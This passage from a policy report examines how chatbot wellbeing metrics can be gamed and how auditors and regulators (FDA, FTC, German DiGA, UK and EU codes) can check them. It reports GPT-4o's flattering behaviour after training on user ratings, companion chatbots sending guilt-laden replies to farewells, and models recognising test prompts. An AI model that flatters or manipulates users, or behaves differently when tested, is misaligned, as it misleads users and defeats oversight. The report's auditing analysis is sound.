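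*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it is used as a target, and only one requires someone whose goals conflict with the measure's purpose. If a developer picks the top scorer among many versions of a chatbot, it selects partly for luck. A measure can also stop working at the extremes. Someone who chats for 20 minutes instead of five may be getting more out of it, but someone who chats for eight hours probably isn't. And a company can raise a measure without improving wellbeing. For example, getting people to click thumbs up more often doesn't make them happier, even though happy people may click it more.

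In the remaining case, somebody exploits the measure for their own ends. An auditor who looks only for this, by searching for hidden code or incriminating emails, will miss the problem at an honest company whose score no longer reflects its users' wellbeing.

### Honest drift: GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

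Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's answers generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call". Two days later it could see that something was wrong, and on the Monday it began a full rollback.

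*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that four employees said users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily. It also reports that the version OpenAI went back to was itself too flattering, as the company's chief executive acknowledged.

Neither account suggests that anyone set out to cheat. An auditor who checked the A/B results would presumably have confirmed them, because users did like the new version. Ratings, preferences and daily visits gave the same result because all three depend on whether people like the product.

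### Deliberate cheating: Volkswagen

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

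Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press that critics had called the EPA's emissions tests predictable, and that researchers at West Virginia University were the first to find Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions, by testing cars on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same wrong result.

A chatbot company could cheat in a similar way by giving a more careful model to accounts it recognises as an auditor's. AI models can also recognise tests on their own. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished internally between test prompts and ordinary use.

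### In-app mood surveys

A company can raise the average answer to a mood survey without changing the product. It can ask people right after a pleasant conversation, or ask only those who open the app several times a week. It can also wait, because people who feel worse may stop using the app and so drop out of the survey.

Suppose 1,000 people start using an app. Half of them gain 10 points on a wellbeing scale and half lose 10, so the true average change is zero. Eight weeks later, 80% of the gainers but only 40% of the losers are still there to answer the survey. The company receives 400 answers of +10 and 200 of −10, and reports an average change of:

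(400 × 10 − 200 × 10) / 600 = +3.3

Every answer is genuine and the arithmetic is correct, but an auditor can detect the problem from the 400 people who started and didn't answer. They include 300 of the people whose scores fell, and their average change is −5. The auditor could contact a random 100 of them and pay them to fill in the survey. If all 100 replied, their average would usually be within 2 points of −5, close enough to show that the +3.3 is badly wrong. In practice some won't reply, so the auditor should report a range.

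An easier check is to compare the people who left with the people who stayed. *Efficacy of Intellect’s self-guided anxiety and worry mobile health programme* reports a trial in which about 35% of each group dropped out, and the dropouts didn't differ significantly from the rest in age, gender or symptoms. *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology”*, a trial of an app for people with mild cognitive impairment, found that the dropouts did differ, for example in cognitive decline and the burden on their caregivers. Such a difference is a warning that dropout may have biased the results. Finding no difference doesn't rule this out, because the gainers and losers in the invented example could have had identical scores at the start.

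The auditor also needs to know when the company took its first measurement. *Digitally managing depression* reports that a trial of the juli app lost half its participants by week eight, most of them in the first two weeks. A company that starts counting two weeks after people sign up would miss most of those dropouts.

### Satisfaction ratings

A simple way for a company to raise satisfaction is to make its chatbot agree with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In the study's preprint (Cheng,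 Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher.

The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation, so they don't know whether anyone lost a friend. But the result is consistent with both what happened at OpenAI and Claude users' above-average approval of conversations that could undermine their judgement.

Auditors can look for flattery in a chatbot's answers. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. An auditor could give a chatbot the same posts before and after an update. If user satisfaction and the rate of siding with the writer both rise, flattery is a likely explanation for the higher satisfaction. The test doesn't depend on Reddit users being an authority on right and wrong,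 because the auditor only needs to see whether the rate has changed.

### Time spent and retention

Companion apps can increase time spent by making it harder to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps and got a manipulative reply to 37% of them, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the companion had something more to tell. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity explained the increase, and enjoyment didn't. (De Freitas's stake in Flourish is a stake in a competitor of these apps.)

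The participants also became more inclined to quit the app. The same trick could therefore raise time spent in the app this month but lower retention next year, so an auditor should ask for both figures.

The manipulative messages appear in the transcripts, so an auditor with an ordinary account can find them by saying goodbye a few hundred times and classifying the replies. With access to the logs, the auditor could also calculate how much of the total time comes after users have tried to leave. This would still miss a lot, because users don't say goodbye in most conversations. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and 12% of those with Flourish.

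Retention can rise because of reminders, or because a chatbot has stored so much about its users that they don't want to start again with another one. Retention is also a common business target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Rates of detected crises

A company can report fewer crises just by detecting fewer. OpenAI acknowledges a trade-off between finding more unsafe conversations and wrongly flagging fewer safe ones, and it chooses where to set the threshold.

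Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,500 of a company's million users are in crisis. A sensitive detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, for a total of about 2,350 flagged users. The company then raises the threshold for flagging, so the detector finds only 60% of the users in crisis and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, for a total of about 1,000. The reported rate has fallen by more than half, although the number of users in crisis hasn't changed.

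A company can have good reasons to move a threshold. OpenAI has said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that it was adjusting them. Such a correction could raise the reported rate even as users became safer. Engineers normally record changes in settings, so an auditor can check those records for the change. The auditor can also run one fixed version of the detector on conversations from before and after the change, and have clinicians read a random sample that includes conversations it didn't flag.

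California will soon collect a figure that companies could game. Under section 22603 of California's Business and Professions Code, companies that operate companion chatbots must report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. An earlier version of the bill would have had them report detected instances of suicidal thoughts instead, according to a California Legislature analysis. A high number of referrals could mean that many users are in distress or that the chatbot detects distress well. The companies must also describe their procedures, but they don't have to report how many users they have or how accurate their detection is. A company that wanted to look safe could lower its number by referring fewer users, which would work against the state's aim.

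### Benchmark scores

Developers can submit many versions to a test and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for one of two anonymous answers. It found that Meta privately tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. The Arena didn't require developers to publish every score or guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error of 5 points, the best score will on average be about 10 points too high.

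Developers can also train on questions that resemble the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena leaderboard.

To check Flourish Science's VERA-MH safety rating, an auditor could ask how many versions the company submitted, then test the chatbot on new scenarios of the same kind. A chatbot that handles distress well should score about the same on the new scenarios, so a large drop would suggest that the developer had tuned it to the old ones.

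### Company-run trials

A randomised trial is harder to game because it has a control group, but the company still chooses the outcomes, the comparator and whether to publish. If the company measures 12 unrelated outcomes, a useless app has a 26% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on at least one of them. If the company runs three such trials, the chance is 60%.

Dropout can bias a trial too. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 trials and found that about 22% of people given a chatbot dropped out, a higher rate than among controls. In *A Gamified Mobile App That Helps People Develop the Metacognitive Skills*, 41 of 100 app users dropped out, compared with 17 of 100 controls. The researchers attributed this partly to the extra effort the app required.

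Suppose the 1,000 app users in the earlier example are the treatment group in a trial, and that half the control group also gain 10 points and half lose 10. If gainers and losers in the control group are equally likely to finish, the average change among its finishers is zero, so a useless app appears to have an effect of +3.3 points.

Trials leave more records than any other measurement. The company should have a list of everyone it randomised, an ethics application written before the results came in, and receipts for payments to participants. An auditor can use these to look for abandoned trials and missing participants, and then redo the analysis.

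### What the defences cost

**Registering outcomes in advance** stops a company from choosing its main outcome after seeing the data. It costs little but takes away some flexibility. If users unexpectedly sleep better, the company has to call that a tentative finding and run another trial to confirm it. A company can still get away with running six trials and advertising one, unless the auditor looks up the other five.

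**If the auditor draws the samples**, the company can't choose which users to survey or which conversations to show. The auditor needs staff to read the samples and access to the company's systems. Users lose some privacy, since a stranger may read what they wrote about their divorce or their suicidal thoughts.

**Unannounced tests on the public version** are the obvious way to counter Volkswagen's method. A week after accusing the company, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions reasonably expected in normal use, and reminded them that they had to supply production cars on request. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned manufacturers that this could slow testing and add mileage to the test cars. A chatbot auditor would need ordinary accounts that the company can't trace, and would have to repeat the tests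 after each major update. These tests may still fail if the model can detect from the messages that it is being tested. Using real users' messages would help, but the users would have to agree.

**Undisclosed test items** are harder to train for. Good Morning America quoted an agency official as saying of the new emissions tests, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are." But secrecy also makes the auditor harder to check. Psychiatrists disagree about what makes a good answer to a suicidal user, and a company that fails a secret test can't dispute the scoring. The items also don't stay secret for long, because the auditor has to send them to the company's servers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring guide and the old items, and keep writing new ones.

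Using several measures makes gaming harder only if they have different weaknesses. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using multiple metrics leads to problems similar to those of using one, and OpenAI's user signals all favoured the flattering model. Counting how often the chatbot sides with the user, or asking users how often they see friends, would help more than adding another approval rating.

Detecting improvement on every measure requires a larger study. Suppose an app improves mood, life satisfaction, loneliness and time spent with other people, and a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each improvement. If the four results are independent, the chance of detecting all four is 41%. Raising that to 80% takes about 60% more participants.

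### From easiest to hardest to game

This ranking is a judgement about how easily a company could game each measurement if nobody outside checked. Crisis rates come first because an engineer can change them in an afternoon without altering the chatbot's answers. Satisfaction and time spent are a little harder to game because the company usually has to change the product, and users may notice.

| Rank | Measurement | Easiest way to game it | Trace | Auditor's best check |
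|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | Rate of detected crises | Raise the detection threshold | Change in settings | Fixed detector, plus a random sample of unflagged conversations |
| 2 | In-app mood survey | Survey only the people who stay | Gap between sign-ups and answers | Follow up a random sample of the missing people |
| 3 | Satisfaction ratings | Agree with users | More answers that side with the user | Same dilemmas before and after an update |
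| 4 | Time spent and retention | Make leaving harder | Replies to farewells | Goodbyes sent from ordinary accounts |
| 5 | Benchmark scores | Submit many versions, publish the best | Unpublished scores; worse results on new items | New, undisclosed items on the public version |
| 6 (hardest) | Company-run trial | Publish only the favourable outcomes | Registration, ethics application, list of participants | Reanalysis that accounts for everyone randomised |

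## How do medical and advertising regulators check health claims made for software?

Companies that make medical devices also run their own trials and want good results, but in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence for many devices before companies can sell them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, can demand the evidence for a health claim after it appears. Both agencies deal with claims about software, so they have already encountered many of the problems a wellbeing auditor would face.

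### How the wording decides who checks

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The FDA determines the intended use from what the company writes about the product and how it designs and distributes it. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease isn't a medical device.

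Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gave the agency's advisory committee three examples that might feel much alike to their users:

| What the app offers | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Daily motivational tips to reduce stress | Not a device |
| A "Skill of the Day" for patients diagnosed with anxiety | Low risk, so the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules |
| Computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, alongside a clinician's treatment | A device that the FDA regulates |

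A company can advertise that its chatbot reduces stress without showing the FDA any evidence, but it generally needs the FDA's authorisation before advertising that the chatbot treats depression. A claim to relieve loneliness probably doesn't trigger an FDA review, because loneliness isn't a psychiatric disorder.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA updated its guidance on general wellness products, mostly to cover newer wearable sensors. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that a company can avoid FDA regulation if its advertising and labels keep to subjects such as sleep or fitness and don't mention diseases or treatment. On January 7, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. That guidance covered whether the software's output is connected to the condition, whether the software computes it correctly, and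 whether using it achieves the intended purpose in the intended patients. Companies still have to show that a regulated device is safe and effective, but they now have less guidance on how. The FDA plans new guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive.

Makers of wellness apps want to keep the current line between wellness products and medical devices. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI telling the committee that wellness products such as Ash can be low-risk under the current rules and shouldn't face overly prescriptive new ones. When a committee member asked how the company separates wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices telling users that Ash can't diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, argued that the two categories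 overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) say many developers deliberately describe their chatbots as wellness or companionship products to avoid device rules, although people regularly use them for mental health regardless of the label.

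The FDA's distinction between wellness products and medical devices also encourages vague claims. Flourish's trial measured depression and found no significant effect. If it had found one, the company could have lost its wellness status by advertising the result, while claiming that the app "improves resilience" carries no such risk. An auditor might reasonably use the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire to check an app, but if the company then quotes the result in an advertisement, the FDA could decide that the company is selling an unauthorised device. The auditor and the company should therefore agree on the wording of any public conclusion before the study starts.

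### What an FDA review involves

Tens of thousands of mental health apps are on the market. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, and none of them used AI. Most need a prescription, and each is for a specific condition, such as insomnia.

The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. Devices in the lowest class mostly go on sale without review. For the others, the company takes one of three routes:

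- **510(k)**, named after a section of the law: the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market.
- **De Novo**: the device has low to moderate risk but nothing similar exists, so the FDA creates a new category. Later products can then use the device as the comparison in their own 510(k)s.
- **Premarket approval**: the device is high-risk, and the company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without leaning on an earlier product.

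The 510(k) route saves a lot of work, but it would be a poor model for wellbeing claims. In the French trial, users of an AI tool became lonelier. Under a similar rule, the tool's maker could have cited Flourish's result by arguing that the two products were "substantially equivalent." Zuckerman told the committee that 510(k) review is also unsuitable for AI mental health tools.

The FDA expects evidence from trials whose outcomes are chosen in advance and represent a meaningful improvement to patients. People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so companies typically randomise participants to the device or to a sham. The sham should look like the device, take up as much of people's time, and match it in everything else except the part that is supposed to work. The FDA also looks for an independent check of the blinding procedures before the main trial begins. The makers of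 Rejoyn, a depression app, tested it against a sham app before the FDA cleared it in 2024.

A sham control is a much stricter comparison than the waiting lists in the Flourish and Therabot trials, but it's harder to design for a chatbot than for a set of exercises. If friendly conversation is the part that works, a sham chatbot that makes friendly conversation will help people too, and the real one will look useless by comparison.

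After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Doctors and patients can also submit reports voluntarily.

Software changes often, and a significant change can require a new submission. To avoid one, a company can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts. For example, a company that wants to replace the AI model underneath its therapy chatbot would use the description of modifications to specify what will change and how well the new version must perform. In the modification protocol, it would explain how it will test the new version, such as by having clinicians grade 1,000 conversations (an invented number) before release. In the impact assessment, it would weigh the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

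Guerrieri listed questions that the FDA hasn't settled about such plans for generative AI, which composes new text or images. They include how specific companies can be about their changes when the technology is so open-ended, and how companies should tell users about automatic updates.

### What the panel advised about AI therapists

The committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would treat major depression in adults who aren't in therapy. The committee's chair said at the start that the meeting wasn't about widely available AI tools, so it didn't cover ChatGPT as most people use it.

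Members saw benefits, including shorter waits and earlier detection of patients who need more care, but worried about missed signs of danger, privacy, and overuse. They wanted comparison groups stronger than a waiting list, outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well patients function in daily life, and data on how often the chatbot misses an emergency. They said trials should exclude as few people as possible and begin with clinicians supervising. Once the product is on sale, they said, its maker should watch for declining performance and for patients who use it too much.

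The members disagreed more about what the comparison should be than about whether one was needed. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, quotes the psychiatrist John Torous as saying, "Compared to what, I think, is the question." Torous suggested as possible comparisons medication, a walk, or a chatbot conversation about something non-medical. The UK trial of GPT-4o's personal advice used almost exactly the last of these.

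The FDA then asked the committee about selling the chatbot without a prescription and about letting it diagnose people by itself. The committee considered both much riskier. For over-the-counter sale, members wanted randomised trials run independently of the developer. The neurologist Ray Dorsey wanted years of safety data on thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands might use the product. Members were even more cautious about children. California now bans unregulated treatment of children by chatbots.

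Existing trials of companion and wellness chatbots have lasted only weeks and fall far below this standard, although millions of people already use such products without a prescription. The comparison is a little unfair because a product for major depression can do more damage than one that offers cheerful conversation, but some people who use chatbots for conversation also have major depression.

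Several outside speakers doubted that the FDA could keep up with constantly changing software. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, proposed that developers test their own products continually while the FDA audits how they do it. That would be an audit of controls, so it couldn't confirm that patients got better. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that a company could use its authorisation to deflect blame when someone is harmed. A company could misuse a private auditor's certificate in the same way.

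### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. By then it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none with generative AI. The FDA says its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

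The FDA suggests rating each product on two scales. One measures how independently the product acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The other measures how bad the consequences would be if its output were wrong.

It also suggests evaluating products somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards evaluate doctors. Traditional software testing checks the outputs from a representative sample of inputs, which is difficult with a chatbot because people can say almost anything to it. The FDA would therefore begin with benchmarking, or standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. A second stage, clinical confirmation, would check performance in real or realistic use. The company would have to test the finished product, not just the AI model inside it (Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). The company would also fix its scoring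 guides, expert graders and pass marks in advance (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026).

Clinical confirmation doesn't necessarily require proof that patients benefit. A company might run the product on old patient records, have actors play patients, run the product alongside real care without anyone using its answers, or have clinicians grade its handling of real cases. These methods all test the product's behaviour. Only the last option on the FDA's list, a study that follows patients forward in time, could show whether they got better, and the FDA doesn't suggest that every product would need one. Medical licensing works in a similar way, since examiners test what candidates know and do without measuring whether their future patients recover. But a doctor usually prescribes treatments that somebody else has already tested on patients,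 whereas an AI therapist is itself the treatment.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also objects that the FDA hasn't explained how a company should set pass marks for a product whose answers vary. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't say which generative AI functions are devices, which is a more basic gap for wellness apps.

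*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules could discourage investment and delay patients' access. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. Developers probably do know their products best, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable evaluation, so giving them responsibility for the results makes an outside check more useful.

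### TEMPO: selling first and measuring later

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer unauthorised devices to patients in a new Medicare payment programme while they collect data. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists what applicants may need to provide, including performance goals, a statistical analysis plan, and a timetable for seeking normal authorisation. Companies can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review.

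The FDA announced the first participant in its pilot, a glucose monitoring programme, in July 2026. MedTech Dive later reported two mental health participants, SonderMind and Limbic. SonderMind's app is for use alongside therapy or medication. In Limbic's product, Unpacked, an AI voice conducts 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone while clinicians review progress and can take over. Limbic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company had submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*).

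The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot, but patients could easily mistake selection for approval.

TEMPO may not settle that question either. The FDA's list of useful information doesn't mention a control group, and depressed patients often improve without treatment. At the Stockholm clinic, the improvement before treatment would be nearly 2 points on the PHQ-9, if the standard deviation is about 5 points. A company whose performance goal was a 2-point improvement could almost reach it with a product that had no effect. The Medicare programme also pays for results, which gives companies a reason to prefer patients who are likely to recover. Real-world data of this kind are better suited to finding safety problems, or to showing that elderly patients will answer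 the phone. The FDA could insist on a comparison when companies later apply for authorisation.

### Pre-Cert: certifying the company

The FDA has also tried judging companies instead of products. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung, for a pilot called Pre-Cert. It planned to examine how well a company develops and monitors its software, then give the companies it trusted a quicker review, or none, for their lower-risk products.

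In its 2022 final report, the FDA concluded that the approach wasn't practical under its existing legal powers and that it would need new ones from Congress. The agency had few suitable products to try the method on, and because it couldn't waive the normal requirements, companies had little to gain from taking part. The pilot never showed that well-run companies make software that works better for patients.

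At the November 2025 meeting, the head of a small software company urged the FDA to revisit company certification, arguing that product-by-product review is slow and expensive. For wellbeing claims, certification could show that a company checks each update for flattery before release, but not that users are less lonely.

### Advertising law and the evidence behind a claim

The FTC can act against a misleading health claim whether or not the product is a medical device. It requires companies to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims, meaning research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept. *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (FTC, 2022), which covers health apps, says this evidence will generally need to come from randomised, controlled trials on people. Customer testimonials can't replace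 it, and the benefit should also be large enough to matter to consumers.

A company needs evidence before making a claim, so the FTC can win a case by showing that the company lacked a reasonable basis for the claim, without proving that the product doesn't work. The FTC also judges the overall impression an advertisement leaves, so a company is responsible for the benefits it implies as well as those it states. Very vague praise, such as "to help you thrive", is harder to challenge.

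The best-known case about software involves Lumosity, a set of brain-training games. Its maker, Lumos Labs, advertised that the games would help people perform better at work and school and protect them from memory loss as they aged. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for these claims and hadn't disclosed that it solicited some testimonials through contests with prizes such as a free iPad. In January 2016, Lumos Labs agreed to pay $2 million of a $50 million judgment, and the FTC suspended the rest because the company couldn't afford it. The company also had to give subscribers an easy way to cancel.

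Lumos Labs could have shown with its own data that people get better at games they practise. The problem was inferring benefits outside the game from higher game scores. A chatbot company makes a similar inference when it treats good answers, or a good mood straight after a chat, as evidence of a better life.

The FTC brought the case only after the advertisements had run for years, and it can't investigate every app. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika, accusing the company of making unproven health claims, misrepresenting research, and designing the chatbot to encourage emotional dependence. The FTC decides whether to pursue such complaints.

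In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. Replika's maker wasn't among them. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell users and parents. Companies must answer such orders, which the FTC can issue to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry is mainly about harms, so it may not establish whether any chatbot delivers the benefits its maker advertises.

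### Germany's provisional listing

Germany's public health insurance pays for some health apps. Doctors can prescribe an app once the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices has added it to the directory of digital health applications (DiGA). The app must already be a certified medical device, so a wellness app with no medical purpose doesn't qualify.

To get a permanent place, the manufacturer has to show in a comparative study that the app benefits either patients' health or how they manage their care. A manufacturer without enough evidence can apply for a provisional place by giving plausible reasons to expect a benefit and submitting a study plan from an independent institution. It then normally has 12 months to prove the benefit, and the Institute can extend this deadline by up to another 12. The Institute removes the app if the proof isn't good enough, and has done so several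 times.

Both DiGA and TEMPO let patients use an app before its benefit is proven. DiGA, the German scheme, is the better test of benefit because it requires a comparison and sets a firm deadline. However, participants know whether they have the app, and the rules allow a comparison with people who don't use it, which is about as lenient as a waiting list. Insurers also complain that they have to pay for apps that may not help, at a price the manufacturer largely sets in the first year.

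### What a private auditor could borrow

Even without legal power, an auditor could require a company to state its product's intended use, as the FDA does. The company would have to name the users, the benefit, the time period and the comparison before the audit began. For example, an auditor could test the claim that a product "reduces loneliness in people over 60 who live alone, after three months, compared with word games". The company may find this less attractive than "makes life better", but it would know exactly what it could advertise if the study succeeded.

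The change plan would also work well for audits. The audit contract could say that the opinion covers only the tested version and any updates within agreed limits. If OpenAI had held such an opinion in April 2025, adding users' thumbs-up ratings to the model's training could have suspended the opinion until someone retested the model. But the auditor would need to know about the change, and a company could conceal it. Doing so would mostly be a breach of contract, whereas a manufacturer that conceals a reportable problem from the FDA risks legal penalties.

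An auditor could adopt the FTC's rule that a company must have evidence for a claim before publishing it. A quick and cheap first check is to ask what studies the company had on the day it published the claim. If it had none, the claim fails and no new trial is needed.

Provisional listing could work privately if someone with financial leverage over the developer enforced the deadline. Germany's deadline matters because public insurers stop paying for an app when it leaves the directory. An employer or university that buys a wellness app for its staff or students could write a similar condition into its contract, ending payment after a year unless an independent trial finds a benefit. Replika's individual subscribers can't negotiate such terms. An app store could enforce a deadline for them by removing unproven claims from listings, but its operator might not want to, since it often takes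 a share of subscription revenue.

A private auditor cannot order OpenAI to answer questions, as the FTC did, or keep a product off the market until the evidence is good enough. An auditor can only refuse to give a favourable opinion. The company can then continue selling the app, keep the refusal confidential if the contract allows it, and try another auditor.

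## What do children's design codes let an auditor check?

A children's design code is a set of legal rules for online products that children use, such as rules on which settings a company must turn on by default. Regulators can enforce these codes, while private auditors depend on a company's cooperation. The European Union and California also require some companies to hire outside auditors. Several of the codes name children's wellbeing as a goal, but nearly all their duties concern what companies do and how they build their products.

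### The UK Children's Code

The Data Protection Act 2018 required the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to write a code on age-appropriate design. Companies had until September 2021 to comply. The code applies to most apps, games, social media and websites that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the company didn't make them for children. Breaking the code isn't illegal in itself, but the ICO and the courts must consider it when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law.

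The code has 15 standards:

| Subject | Standards | How an auditor could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on children | Best interests of the child; impact assessments; detrimental use of data | Read the company's written reasoning and the evidence behind it |
| Data and settings | Default settings; data minimisation; data sharing; geolocation; profiling | Open a child's account and inspect the settings and data flows |
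| Age and parents | Age-appropriate application; parental controls | Try to sign up with a false age; test the controls |
| Information and rights | Transparency; policies and community standards; online tools | Ask children to read the notices and use the tools |
| Other design | Nudge techniques; connected toys and devices | Inspect the screens and devices |

The best-interests standard, which comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, requires a company to make children's best interests a primary consideration when it designs a service. Those interests include health, safety and wellbeing. An auditor can easily check whether the company considered them, because there should be a document, but it's much harder to check whether the company was right about what serves them. For example, a chatbot that remembers a shy 14-year-old's worries might comfort the child or make it harder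 for the child to stop talking to the chatbot, and the code has no test to determine which.

The ICO said in September 2022 that it had audited nine organisations under the code. In its data protection audits, the ICO typically reads policies, interviews staff and rates how reliable a company's procedures are, so these are mainly audits of controls. The ICO also credited the code with visible product changes, such as YouTube turning off autoplay by default for under-18s and Google stopping them from switching on location history. Anyone with a teenager's account could confirm both changes, but neither shows that teenagers slept better or felt happier.

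In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap hadn't properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. Snap did a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. The investigation was useful, but it didn't require Snap to show that teenagers were better off with My AI than without it.

### Europe's yearly audits

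Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The requirement doesn't cover smaller companion apps.

The largest platforms have to assess whether their services could seriously harm people's physical and mental wellbeing, and then reduce the risk. Under Article 28, platforms open to minors must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security. An auditor has to decide what words like these mean before testing a platform against them.

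The European Commission's rules for the audits require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. When platforms published the first reports in late 2024, auditors had no official guidance on Article 28 and often relied on the platforms' own definitions of unclear terms. As a result, two platforms could both get a "positive" for meeting different standards, and the auditors' conclusions about minors mostly covered whether measures such as private accounts and advertising limits were in place.

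In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on Article 28, which recommend private accounts by default and switching off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and push notifications. Later auditors have something more definite to check, although the guidelines aren't binding. (The Act also gives approved researchers separate rights to request data.)

### California's 2022 code in court

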